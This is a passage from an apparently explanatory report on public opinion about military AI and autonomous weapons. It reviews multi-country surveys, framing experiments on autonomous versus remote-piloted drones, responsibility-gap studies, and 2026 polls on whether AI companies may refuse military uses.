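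| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

In all nine countries, people gave the lowest rating to the defence system that destroys enemy units on its own. Ratings for the other five uses were close together. Americans, for example, rated AI that picks targets for air strikes only 0.14 points below AI that controls jamming drones, but rated the defence system another half a point lower. Ratings fell when the machine both acted alone and killed. Automation alone does not explain the drop, since the jamming drones also act without a human and people rated them about as highly as the evacuation software.

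However, the uses in the grid differ in more than lethality and automation, unlike in a controlled experiment. Jamming a radio and planning an evacuation, for example, are different activities. The lethal use in the middle of the grid is software that suggests attacks to people, and no item covers a supervised weapon like the Phalanx gun. The drop therefore cannot show whether the public wants a person to approve each attack or would settle for one who can intervene.

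The last item's wording probably raised its ratings. It describes a defence system on a battlefield, which suggests soldiers under attack and no civilians nearby. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition.

### Where the middle of the scale is

Jungherr and colleagues conclude that the public is not generally opposed to military AI, because the average rating in every country and for every use is above the scale's midpoint, which they give as 3.5. But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4:

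$$\frac{1+7}{2} = 4$$

Of the 54 averages in the table, 53 are still above the correct midpoint of 4, most of them comfortably. The exception is the British rating of the autonomous defence system, at 3.89. Elsewhere the paper describes this rating as below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4.

The correction doesn't show that the British reject such weapons. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 1.94 among the 767 British respondents who rated the item. That gives the average a margin of error of

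$$1.96 \times \frac{1.94}{\sqrt{767}} \approx 0.14$$

so the true figure could be slightly above 4. In Germany the average was 4.15 with a similar margin, which puts it only just above the middle. In both countries a neutral average conceals strong disagreement. If people had chosen the seven numbers equally often, the standard deviation would have been 2, and the British answers were almost as spread out as that.

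Another reason for caution is that the averages leave out people who gave no rating. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and the share who did so for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Jungherr and colleagues found that these respondents tended to have stronger moral objections to autonomous killing and to see fewer benefits in AI, so they would probably have given lower ratings. In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous defence system. If their ratings had averaged 3, the French average would have been 3.96 instead of 4.42.

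The evidence therefore supports the claim of general acceptance well for satellite analysis, evacuation planning and jamming, and fairly well for software that helps people choose targets. People in China, Taiwan and Spain leaned towards accepting weapons that kill on their own, while the British and Germans were divided.

### Which attitudes go with support

Jungherr and colleagues also asked what kind of person supports military AI. They had three candidate explanations, which they registered publicly before collecting the data. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, as a matter of machines deciding over life and death, or as an instrument of military power. They averaged each person's six ratings into one support score and used a regression, which estimates how support changes with one attitude while the others stay the same. Leaving out age, gender and education,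 the result was

$$S = c + 0.45B + 0.17H + 0.10R + 0.10O - 0.01P - 0.02T$$

where every attitude runs from 1 to 7. $S$ is support, and $c$ is a starting level that differs by country. $B$ is how much good people expect AI to do for society, and $H$ is hawkishness, meaning how willing they are to accept military force. $R$ is how dangerous they think AI is. $O$ is confidence in international rules, $P$ is principled opposition to machines that kill, and $T$ is trust in the major powers.

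The perceived benefits of AI are the strongest predictor of support for military AI. The model predicts that someone who rates AI's benefits at 5 will support military AI by 0.9 points more than an otherwise identical person who rates them at 3. The same difference in hawkishness adds about a third of a point. Jungherr and colleagues infer that everyday experience of AI, even of "smart toasters", may influence views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does.

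The survey cannot show that liking AI causes support for its military use, because it measured both at the same time. Part of the link may also come from the questions. Two of the four benefits in the survey are that AI will help governments manage crises and that it will help humanity deal with existential threats, and agreeing with either is already close to approving of AI for security.

Principled opposition had almost no effect on the overall support score. Jungherr and colleagues measured this opposition with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The near-zero result averages opposite effects, since each additional point of opposition went with 0.03 points more support for the non-lethal uses and 0.06 points less for the lethal ones. For the autonomous defence system alone, each point went with 0.13 points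 less support. This last analysis was not in the registered plan, but the result makes sense because a person can object to machines that kill without objecting to software that reads satellite images.

Even for the defence system, expected benefits outweighed principled opposition by about four to one. Many people also seem to hold the principle without applying it. Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet they rated a system that does so at 4.31. The Spanish averages, 6.09 and 4.87, are even harder to reconcile. There was a similar overlap in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Respondents may have thought that destroying an attacking unit in self-defence is not a life-and-death decision, or they may simply have agreed with a statement that sounded right.

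People who saw greater dangers in AI were more supportive of its military use, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some respondents reason, as governments do in an arms race, that if AI is dangerous and rivals will have it, their own country needs it too. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may simply think that AI is important. A tendency to agree with survey statements could also explain the result. Jungherr and colleagues measured benefits, risks and confidence in international rules by asking people to agree or disagree, so anyone inclined to give high numbers would score high on all three and on support as well. This explanation fits another unexpected result, that people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, not less as predicted.

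Support also varies with age, and the pattern seems to have reversed since the Ipsos polls. In 2020 opposition to autonomous weapons rose with age, from 54% among people under 35 to 69% among those aged 50 to 74. In the United States in 2017, 41% of people under 35 supported the weapons, compared with 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In the nine-country study, older people were more supportive, by roughly a third of a point across a 40-year age difference, and American polls from 2025 and 2026 also found more support among older people. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions differ and the nine-country study's regression holds attitudes such as hawkishness constant. But the newer results come from two independent sets of surveys, so the reversal is unlikely to be an artifact of one questionnaire.

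### How different the countries are

Only about 5% of the variation in support lies between countries. The calculation divides the variance between countries (0.079) by the total variance, which also includes the variance among people within a country (1.57):

$$\frac{0.079}{0.079 + 1.57} \approx 0.048$$

Measured by standard deviation, a typical country's average is about 0.3 points from the overall average, while a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of a person's opinion. When Jungherr and colleagues took people's attitudes into account, the variance between countries fell by 48%, which suggests that countries differ largely because some have more people who are hopeful about AI or comfortable with military force.

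But the 5% can mislead, because opinions vary so much within every country that even large national differences make up a small share of the total variation. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, opposition ranged from 36% in India to 76% in Sweden, a 40-point gap. Yet by the same kind of calculation, differences between the poll's 28 countries account for under 3% of the variation.

China and Taiwan gave military AI the highest ratings of the nine publics. They were also the most optimistic about AI's benefits, averaging 5.24 and 5.00, which fits the regression. Finland's results are evidence against another possible explanation, the threat that China and Taiwan each see in the other. Finns share a long border with Russia, trust it less than any of the other eight publics do, and are more hawkish than the Germans, Italians or Spanish, yet they gave military AI the second-lowest rating. They were also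 the least optimistic about AI, averaging 4.11.

Italians were the least hawkish of the nine publics, but they rated military AI higher than the French, Americans, Germans, Finns and British did.

The UK fits neither pattern. Its public was more hawkish than any except China's and more optimistic about AI than Germany's, France's or Finland's, but it gave the lowest ratings to five of the six uses and the second lowest to the sixth. The British also rated AI's risks as high, which usually goes with more support in this data. Nothing that Jungherr and colleagues measured explains this result well.

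In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more. Trust in the United States had a similar small effect among the British and Americans. In Finland, moving from complete trust in Russia to none would raise support by only about 0.3 points. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including in Taiwan.

The table's ranking of countries is less reliable than it looks. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in different countries use the scale in only roughly the same way, so small differences between averages may reflect translation or answering habits. The order also depends on the survey. In 2020, 66% of Spaniards opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 56% of people in the UK. In 2026, Spaniards rated the autonomous defence system almost a full point higher than the British did. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came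 between the two surveys, but the questions also changed, from weapons used "in war" to a system that defends. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, directly tests how such circumstances change people's answers.

### Undecided publics

The French stood out for their uncertainty in 2020 and again in 2026. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) also found the French unusually uncertain, and the Japanese even more so. For the study, YouGov surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States between December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It asked which stories about AI in war they knew from films, books and games, whether the stories had influenced them, and why.

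The best-known story in all four countries was one in which AI gives armies smarter weapons. The machine uprising familiar from the *Terminator* films had much less influence in Japan, where 34% of respondents said that none of the four stories had affected their thinking, compared with 9% in India. Indian respondents were the most positive about military AI, and some wrote that it would help their army or save lives. More than a quarter of Indian respondents named films, mostly Indian ones such as *Robot*. Several Japanese respondents rejected war altogether, and others mentioned their country's pacifist constitution.

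Bode and colleagues conclude that people in all four countries lean against weaponised AI and mostly favour regulating it. Their evidence is weaker than that from the Ipsos polls because it comes from open-ended answers, many of which were uninformative. When asked to explain how popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, 76% of Japanese, 58% of French, 50% of Indian and 42% of American respondents said they did not know. Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, and some of those appeared to be AI-generated. Bode and colleagues analysed the answers as texts and did not test differences between countries statistically.

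Their results matter for a legal argument. The Martens Clause in the laws of war protects people in situations that no treaty covers, partly on the basis of "the dictates of public conscience". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch have used the Ipsos polls as evidence that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons. Bode and colleagues question this because many people seem to know too little about the weapons to have a settled view. A campaigner could reply that people need no technical knowledge to believe that a machine should not decide to kill, and in the 2020 Ipsos poll 66% of opponents gave a moral reason of that kind. But French and Japanese respondents were often unsure, which makes it harder to claim that the public conscience is settled.

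Elsewhere, people object most when no human is in control, but this pattern may be weaker in Japan. A 2024 Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto, included in a review by Biały and colleagues, found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Respondents who object to war in general might make little distinction between the two.

### What answers from China can show

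Chinese respondents appear to be among the world's most enthusiastic about military AI, but their answers are harder to interpret than most, partly because pollsters need official permission. Bode and colleagues planned to survey China and Russia, but YouGov did not receive legal approval in either country, so France and India replaced them. Ipsos did survey China for the nine-country study, but its questions refer to "the military" and "enemy units" in general and mention no actual Chinese weapon, conflict or opponent.

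Respondents may also be guarded when a stranger asks them about the army. Chinese respondents rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at 6.17 out of 7, and their answers varied little. Americans rated their trust in the United States at 4.64, and their answers varied widely. The difference could reflect real pride, caution or both, and a survey cannot separate them. Respondents also had to rate the benefit of AI helping parties communicate with voters, which makes little sense in a one-party state.

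Comparisons between a respondent's own answers are safer, because the differences between ratings would still be informative if caution raised them all by a similar amount. Chinese respondents rated the autonomous defence system 0.42 points below AI that suggests attack options, a bigger drop than in Taiwan (0.22) or Finland (0.36). So people in China also seem reluctant to let machines kill on their own, though the true level of reluctance is unknown. Trends are much less informative. Opposition in the Ipsos polls rose from 36% in 2017 to 60% in 2018, then fell to 53% in 2020, among a group that was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

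Even an accurate figure for Chinese support would not show how much public opinion limits the government. Chinese leaders may care what the public thinks, but they do not risk losing votes when they ignore a widely held view, as parties in a democracy do.

### The missing publics

None of these surveys covered Ukraine, where soldiers and civilians have more experience of military AI than almost anyone else. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that their study also leaves out Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. The Ipsos polls included those six countries, but their last round for the campaign was in 2020, before the invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza. Opposition in Israel had already risen from 41% in 2018 to 53% in 2020.

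Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reports a newer poll of 20,025 adults in 27 countries, conducted in autumn 2024 for Lex International. The countries are the same as on the campaign's 2020 list, except that Russia is missing. South Africa is the only African country in any of the Ipsos polls, and Saudi Arabia, included in some of them, is the only Arab one. None of the polls included people in Iran, Yemen or Gaza, who are more likely than most to be targeted with these weapons.

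## What experiments show about why people accept or reject autonomous weapons

In the nine-country survey, people who expected more good from AI also accepted more of its military uses, but the survey could not show what would change their minds. Survey experiments can, within limits, because they assign people to groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance in age, party, trust in the army and every other trait, including unmeasured ones.

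Experiments can also separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of weapons. A pacifist who tells a pollster that she opposes autonomous weapons may object to all weapons equally. If a researcher makes her choose between a drone with a human pilot and one without, she has no reason to favour either unless autonomy matters to her.

### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objection

In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons without describing any situation, and about 55% opposed them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that the answer depended on the situation, and in 2015 he put a version of her question to American volunteers online. Among those who read no scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them, and the rest were unsure.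 Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they worked better than the alternatives, or that they worked no better.

Support reached 61% when the weapons were described as protecting soldiers and outperforming the alternatives, compared with 41% when they were described as being for attack and performing no better. Both figures come second-hand from a review by Biały and colleagues, which describes the experiment without naming Horowitz. If the figures are right, the favourable description raised support by about 20 points. The 41% is close to the 38% support among people who read no scenario, so those people were probably not picturing a weapon that saves soldiers' lives.

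Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, the standard in the Martens Clause that campaigners rely on. Carpenter objected in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that his scenarios had people assume the weapons' advantages but never their dangers, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She also argued that a conscience consists of moral beliefs, which people can hold while sometimes giving way to practical needs. She compared this with torture, which some people accept when asked to assume that it works and that a bomb is ticking, although a majority of Americans opposed it even in such scenarios throughout the Bush years.

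Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had not tried to measure the public conscience. He had picked scenarios favourable to the weapons because Carpenter had already found opposition. If people had still opposed the weapons after reading the best case for them, he wrote, that would have been especially strong evidence of deep opposition. He also doubted that a question asked without context gets at a truer opinion, because most people know little about these weapons, may make up an answer on the spot, and will hear politicians describe them favourably or unfavourably before any real decision.

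Horowitz's experiment shows that military usefulness can raise support for autonomous weapons. It cannot show how much an unfavourable description would lower support, and in a real debate people would hear both favourable and unfavourable descriptions. Research on ordinary drones suggests that such descriptions affect support. Carpenter cited work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who found that many polls had inflated support for drone strikes by assuming in the question that the strikes were legal and effective. Support dropped when Kreps removed those assumptions, and again when she mentioned civilian casualties.

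### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka of Charles University in Prague report the most detailed experiment on why people accept or reject autonomous weapons. They tested three common objections: that the weapons will hit the wrong people, that nobody will be held responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine is an indignity.

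The experiment, run in June 2022, surveyed 999 American adults from an online volunteer panel, with quotas for gender and party. Everyone read about a UN-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force suspects that insurgents are training in a village, and its commander must choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot picks the target, and an autonomous drone, whose computer program picks it. Both keep the troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

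The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistakes. One group received no further information. Three groups read that data from previous operations showed the risk to be equal for both drones, or somewhat or much higher for the remote-controlled drone, depending on the group. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

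Only 7% of the first group chose the autonomous drone. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives the other effects as odds ratios. The odds of an answer that a share $p$ of people give are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The odds in the first group were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Telling people that the risks were equal roughly doubled them (an odds ratio of 2.01), which gives

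$$0.075 \times 2.01 \approx 0.151, \qquad \frac{0.151}{1 + 0.151} \approx 13\%$$

Continuing in the same way, with ratios of 10.24 and 1.24, gives the approximate shares for the other two groups.

| What respondents read about the risk of hitting civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
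| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is larger than any wording effect in the American polls. Once the autonomous drone was the safer one, how much safer it was seemed to matter little. But with about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the last 5-point difference is around 10 points, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

The rise from 7% to 13% shows that some people had assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous. The researchers checked this by asking another 300 Americans to estimate the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it. When the first group explained their choices in their own words, most of those who preferred the human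 pilot mentioned mistakes.

Telling people that officers would be accountable made no measurable difference. People may not care much about accountability when they choose a weapon, or a single sentence about officers may not have reassured them. A further survey of 1,037 Americans favours the first explanation. Most respondents thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability (57%) and moral responsibility (55%) for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to choose it.

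The researchers could not vary dignity in the same way, because any killing by a machine would involve the supposed indignity. Instead they surveyed their respondents again a month later, and 836 answered. They measured each person's concern for dignity by averaging their answers to three questions: whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether a machine that carried out executions by itself would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But when the risk figures showed the autonomous drone to be even modestly safer, people largely set this concern aside.

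Even that limited link is hard to interpret, because someone who agrees that only humans should be allowed to kill humans has nearly said that the commander should use the human pilot. The measure therefore partly overlaps with the choice it is meant to explain. When the 1,037 respondents compared the two drones directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity, although 41% thought being killed by the computer program was less ethical. One respondent wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". People may feel it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill even if they don't see it as an indignity.

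### Four countries and two kinds of enemy

Boko Haram is a terrorist group, and people may approve of almost any weapon against terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal*. As before, they varied the risk of hitting the wrong target, but they also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

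The team's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that risk affected people's views in similar ways in all four countries. The enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey. The summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers can't tell from it whether any other country matched the 48-point jump in the United States.

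The result on the enemy removes one objection to the Nigerian scenario, that support came from its choice of villain. It also helps explain Gallup's finding that support rises when other countries have the weapons. If a hostile state raises support no more than a terrorist group does, Gallup's respondents were probably reacting to the other countries' weapons rather than to the countries themselves. An earlier American survey found a similar jump, from 30% to 45%, when it mentioned that adversaries were developing AI for war.

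### Who gets the blame

Some philosophers think responsibility is the strongest reason to ban autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argued that nobody can justly be blamed, because the programmers and commander did not control the decision and a machine cannot be punished. On this view, a state may not fight a war in which nobody can be blamed for such an act.

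Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's story into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Respondents read a randomly assigned version in which the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system. They rated how wrong the act was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

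People thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations depending on the country, a medium to large difference. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the pilot's and the general's responsibility scores, the results for the two versions did not differ significantly. Only about 50 people in each country read each version, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

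So respondents did not see the responsibility gap that Sparrow did. They shifted some of the blame to the general and left much of it on the machine. In the United States and Germany, the average rating of the AI's moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale, even though hardly any philosopher thinks a machine can deserve blame. This may explain why the promise of accountable officers did not increase support in the Nigerian scenario, since people may already have assumed that someone would answer for a massacre.

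*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative American sample that varied how much a drone did by itself. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomous the drone was. This is consistent with Kneer and Christen's finding that the general who sent the AI got more blame than the general who sent Woods, since the operator of an autonomous drone makes fewer decisions, while the general still chose to send it. But the general who sent the AI got less blame than Woods himself, and Kneer and Christen warn that a state could therefore reduce the blame that falls on any one person by handing the decision to a machine.

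Zwald and colleagues also found that autonomy had little effect on whether people thought a system was reliable, although the kind of trust people place in one another fell as autonomy rose. The reliability finding seems to contradict the estimates of 55% and 37% in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In that study, people rated two drones side by side, which may have led them to look for a contrast, whereas in a typical survey experiment each respondent reads about only one system. If this explains the difference, doubts about reliability will be strongest when a politician or journalist compares the machine with a human pilot.

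People also seem to expect different things of human pilots and autonomous drones. The paper *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Respondents blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an autonomous drone about equally for either decision. Perhaps people see a pilot who cancels a strike as failing in a duty that they don't think a machine has.

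### Conviction or consequences

If people oppose autonomous weapons out of fixed moral conviction, better technology will not weaken their opposition, and a government that deploys the weapons will face the same objections in twenty years. But if they object because of the consequences they expect, their opposition will last only as long as they believe that machines make more mistakes than humans.

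People's concern with the consequences of autonomous weapons has been measured better than their objections on principle. Telling Americans that an autonomous drone was somewhat less likely to hit civilians changed the views of about half the sample. Similar information also changed views in Brazil, Germany and China. People who preferred a human pilot mostly talked about errors when explaining why. In the nine-country survey, support was much more closely related to expected benefits than to principled opposition to machines that kill.

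The same table also has evidence that some people object to autonomous weapons out of conviction. When the two drones were equally likely to kill civilians, about 87% still wanted the human pilot. Fear of accidents can't fully explain that preference, because the scenario ruled out any difference in accidents. When the human pilot was much more likely to kill civilians, about a third still chose the pilot, accepting a higher stated risk to civilians to keep a human in charge.

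Other findings support this. In open-ended answers to Carpenter's 2013 survey, opponents tended to cite moral principles, along with some fear of a robot future, while supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces. Good Authority, a political science website, likewise found that supporters rarely gave humanitarian reasons and spoke of "our troops". In a 2015 online survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, which Biały and colleagues include in their review, 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon than an autonomous one. Concern for one's own army cannot explain that answer, but fear of a machine's mistakes could.

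The third who never switched may not all have objected on principle. Some may not have believed the figures, which required them to accept that a machine identifies civilians better than a person does, when most people assume the opposite. The researchers tested whether respondents remembered the risk percentage, but a person can remember a number and think it is false. Asking whether they believed it would have separated the sceptics from the people who object to any killing by machine. Without that question, a third is best read as an upper limit on the share of Americans who object firmly enough to accept more civilian deaths, at least among people who join online panels.

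The people who did switch want a person to decide when nothing else is at stake, but they give up that preference when keeping it would mean more civilian deaths. Choosing the weapon that kills fewer bystanders is a moral choice, as Carpenter acknowledged when she noted that some supporters sincerely believe autonomous weapons would protect civilians better than soldiers can. Horowitz made the related point that people can reach a moral judgement by weighing likely results. The experiments therefore show that about half of respondents put the moral duty to spare civilians above the rule that only humans may decide to kill.

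Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because few weapons carry a stronger taboo. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying a weapons laboratory in Syria. According to a commenter on Carpenter's post, 39% preferred a nuclear strike that was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Many people may set aside a real and widely professed taboo when a survey offers them a military advantage.

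*Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes from these results that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling targets from civilians, and that bans may therefore not last. The experiment's design does not fully support this conclusion. Respondents had to choose one of two drones and could not call off the strike, so a person who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons could, without contradiction, pick the autonomous drone as the less harmful option in that village. The experiment also never presented the autonomous drone as the more dangerous one. Support was already at 7%, so it would have had little room to fall, but a bad record could matter a great deal to a public that had come to accept the weapons.

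The researchers advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the moral argument, because an argument that rests only on accidents weakens as the software improves. Supporters of autonomous weapons can respond by publishing evidence that the weapons work.

### Hypothetical wars and real ones

In every scenario above, the researcher told respondents how often each weapon made mistakes. Nobody can do that with the same authority in a real war. The army that fires the weapon has a reason to understate its errors, the enemy has a reason to exaggerate them, and investigators may take months to establish who died. A 61% preference for the safer drone might shrink a good deal if respondents had only its owner's word that it was safer.

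Scenarios also leave out most of what people learn about a strike, including who was hit. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2025), the political scientist Paul Lushenko describes two of his earlier experiments on American drone strikes, in which support was highest among people who read nothing about the target's skin colour, sex or location. He takes this to mean that such details can humanize a target and lower support. He and his colleagues have since run an experiment on Americans and Israelis that varies both how a target is described or pictured and whether a human operator or a machine makes the decision. He had no results to report when he wrote in November 2025, but they should help show whether the tidy village in Nigeria made the autonomous drone easier to accept.

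Experiments with soldiers come closer to real decisions. A paper whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close copy of the software that recommends targets in actual operations. Participants tended to distrust the software, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. This is the opposite of automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests, which many critics fear. Features that explained a recommendation made participants less distrustful and more thoughtful about it. The strikes were simulated, and the software only gave advice. But the soldiers, like the American civilians, seem to trust machines least when bystanders are most at risk.

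How long any of these effects last is unknown. In other areas of politics, the influence of a single message often fades within days or weeks, particularly once people hear the other side. The 61% reflects choices people made minutes after reading a risk figure. The Czech team surveyed its respondents again a month later, but to measure concern for dignity, not whether the risk figures still had an effect. It had also given everyone a short debriefing at the end of the first survey to counteract the effects of what they had read.

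Real events could have a more lasting effect, because people hear about them repeatedly. Armies in Ukraine already use weapons with a good deal of autonomy. Lushenko mentions Russian Lancet drones that attack preselected targets without human oversight, and Ukrainian drones that strike autonomously with help from smaller scouts. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after reports of these weapons, or of AI-aided targeting in Iran, to find out whether the reports changed opinion.

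In *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. Opposition to the military uses rose slightly, but both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of the cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of the weapons. That fits poorly with the idea from the nine-country study that everyday experience of AI makes people comfortable with its military use, and it gives some reason to doubt that the spread of chatbots alone will have that effect.

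The University of Maryland's treaty question is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in wartime. Support for a ban fell by 7 points between March 2024 and the summer of 2025, while the war in Ukraine was making drones familiar. Many other things happened in those months, so the drop may have had other causes, and both surveys were taken before the reports from Iran. Quinnipiac asked about AI selecting targets in March 2026, but there is no earlier result for the same wording to compare with its 36%, so it is unclear whether the fighting changed anyone's opinion.

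## Whether the public thinks companies may refuse military uses

The war in Iran coincided with an argument about who should decide how the American military uses AI. Eight polls covered the argument. The first was on 25 February 2026, two days before Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the last appeared in May. In nearly all of them, more people sided with the company than with the government. Republicans were the main exception, but the share who sided with the company ranged from 14% to 65% depending on the question.

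Nobody seems to have published a national poll on the dispute since the courts ruled in August and September. The available polls therefore reflect opinion when the dispute was new and most people knew little about it. In Morning Consult's February survey for ITIF, 56% had heard "not much" or nothing about it, and 12% had heard a lot.

### What the pollsters asked

Several of the polls came from organisations with a stake in the results. ITIF paid for the February survey, and Americans for Responsible Innovation paid Morning Consult for another in March. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, commissioned a survey of likely voters from Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling firm. Robbins (2026) reported a marketing agency's survey in an article for defence technology companies. EMI (2026), which sells survey samples, used its questions partly to compare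 online panels.

The other three had no client with an obvious interest. YouGov ran The Economist/YouGov (2026) for the British magazine. The polling firm Change Research published *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), and a political consultancy recorded spoken answers for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026).

None of the eight reported a probability sample. The Quinnipiac University Poll drew one in March and published results on AI targeting and surveillance, but none on whether companies may refuse military uses.

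The table leaves out Slingshot's spoken answers, which don't reduce to percentages for and against.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Company's side | Government's side | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Do technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees? | 67% | – | – |
| | | May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
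| | | Is penalising Anthropic overreach, or necessary? | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| | | Should emergency laws force companies to comply? | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses? | Not offered | 28% | 41% negotiate, 31% unsure |
| Data for Progress | 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel access for military operations? | 53% | 39% | 9% |
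| | | And for analysing citizens' personal data? | 66% | 29% | 6% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI any way it wants? | 44% | 25% | 32% |
| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Who decides if a company objects to some military uses? | 42% | 17% | 23% compromise, 18% other |
| | | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 21% |
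| Robbins | March, 1,000 respondents | Approve of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| | | Should companies have a say in military AI use? | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| EMI | Spring, sample size not published | Support AI companies limiting government or military use? | 47% | 20% | 33% |

Some of these questions are about whether companies should set limits, some about whether they may, and some about whether the government can force them to comply or punish them for refusing. A person can answer yes to one and no to another.

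### From a duty to a penalty

The question on which 67% said companies have a responsibility to set limits did not ask respondents to weigh those limits against anything else. A respondent could agree while thinking of a chatbot that won't explain how to build a bomb. When Morning Consult set a company's right to restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons against full military access for national security, support for the company's right fell to 53%. It fell from 65% to 43% among Republicans and from 73% to 58% among Democrats. ITIF's press release called Democratic support "largely steady", which is hard to reconcile with a 15-point drop.

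Republicans favoured using emergency laws to force compliance, as Hegseth had threatened to do, by 54% to 29%. Since 65% of Republicans also thought companies have a responsibility to set limits, at least 19% of Republicans must have held both views. The two are compatible, because a person can want suppliers to resist misuse of their products and still think the state can overrule them in an emergency.

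Data for Progress first gave respondents the Pentagon's reason for wanting unrestricted access, which was to keep an advantage over China and Russia, and then the companies' objection to weapons that kill without human approval. Agreeing with the statement meant siding with the government, so the format probably worked against the sponsor, Demand Progress. Its headline, *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), still overstated the results by presenting them as opposition to the government's military plans, since a voter could favour AI in war and not want the government to commandeer a company's product.

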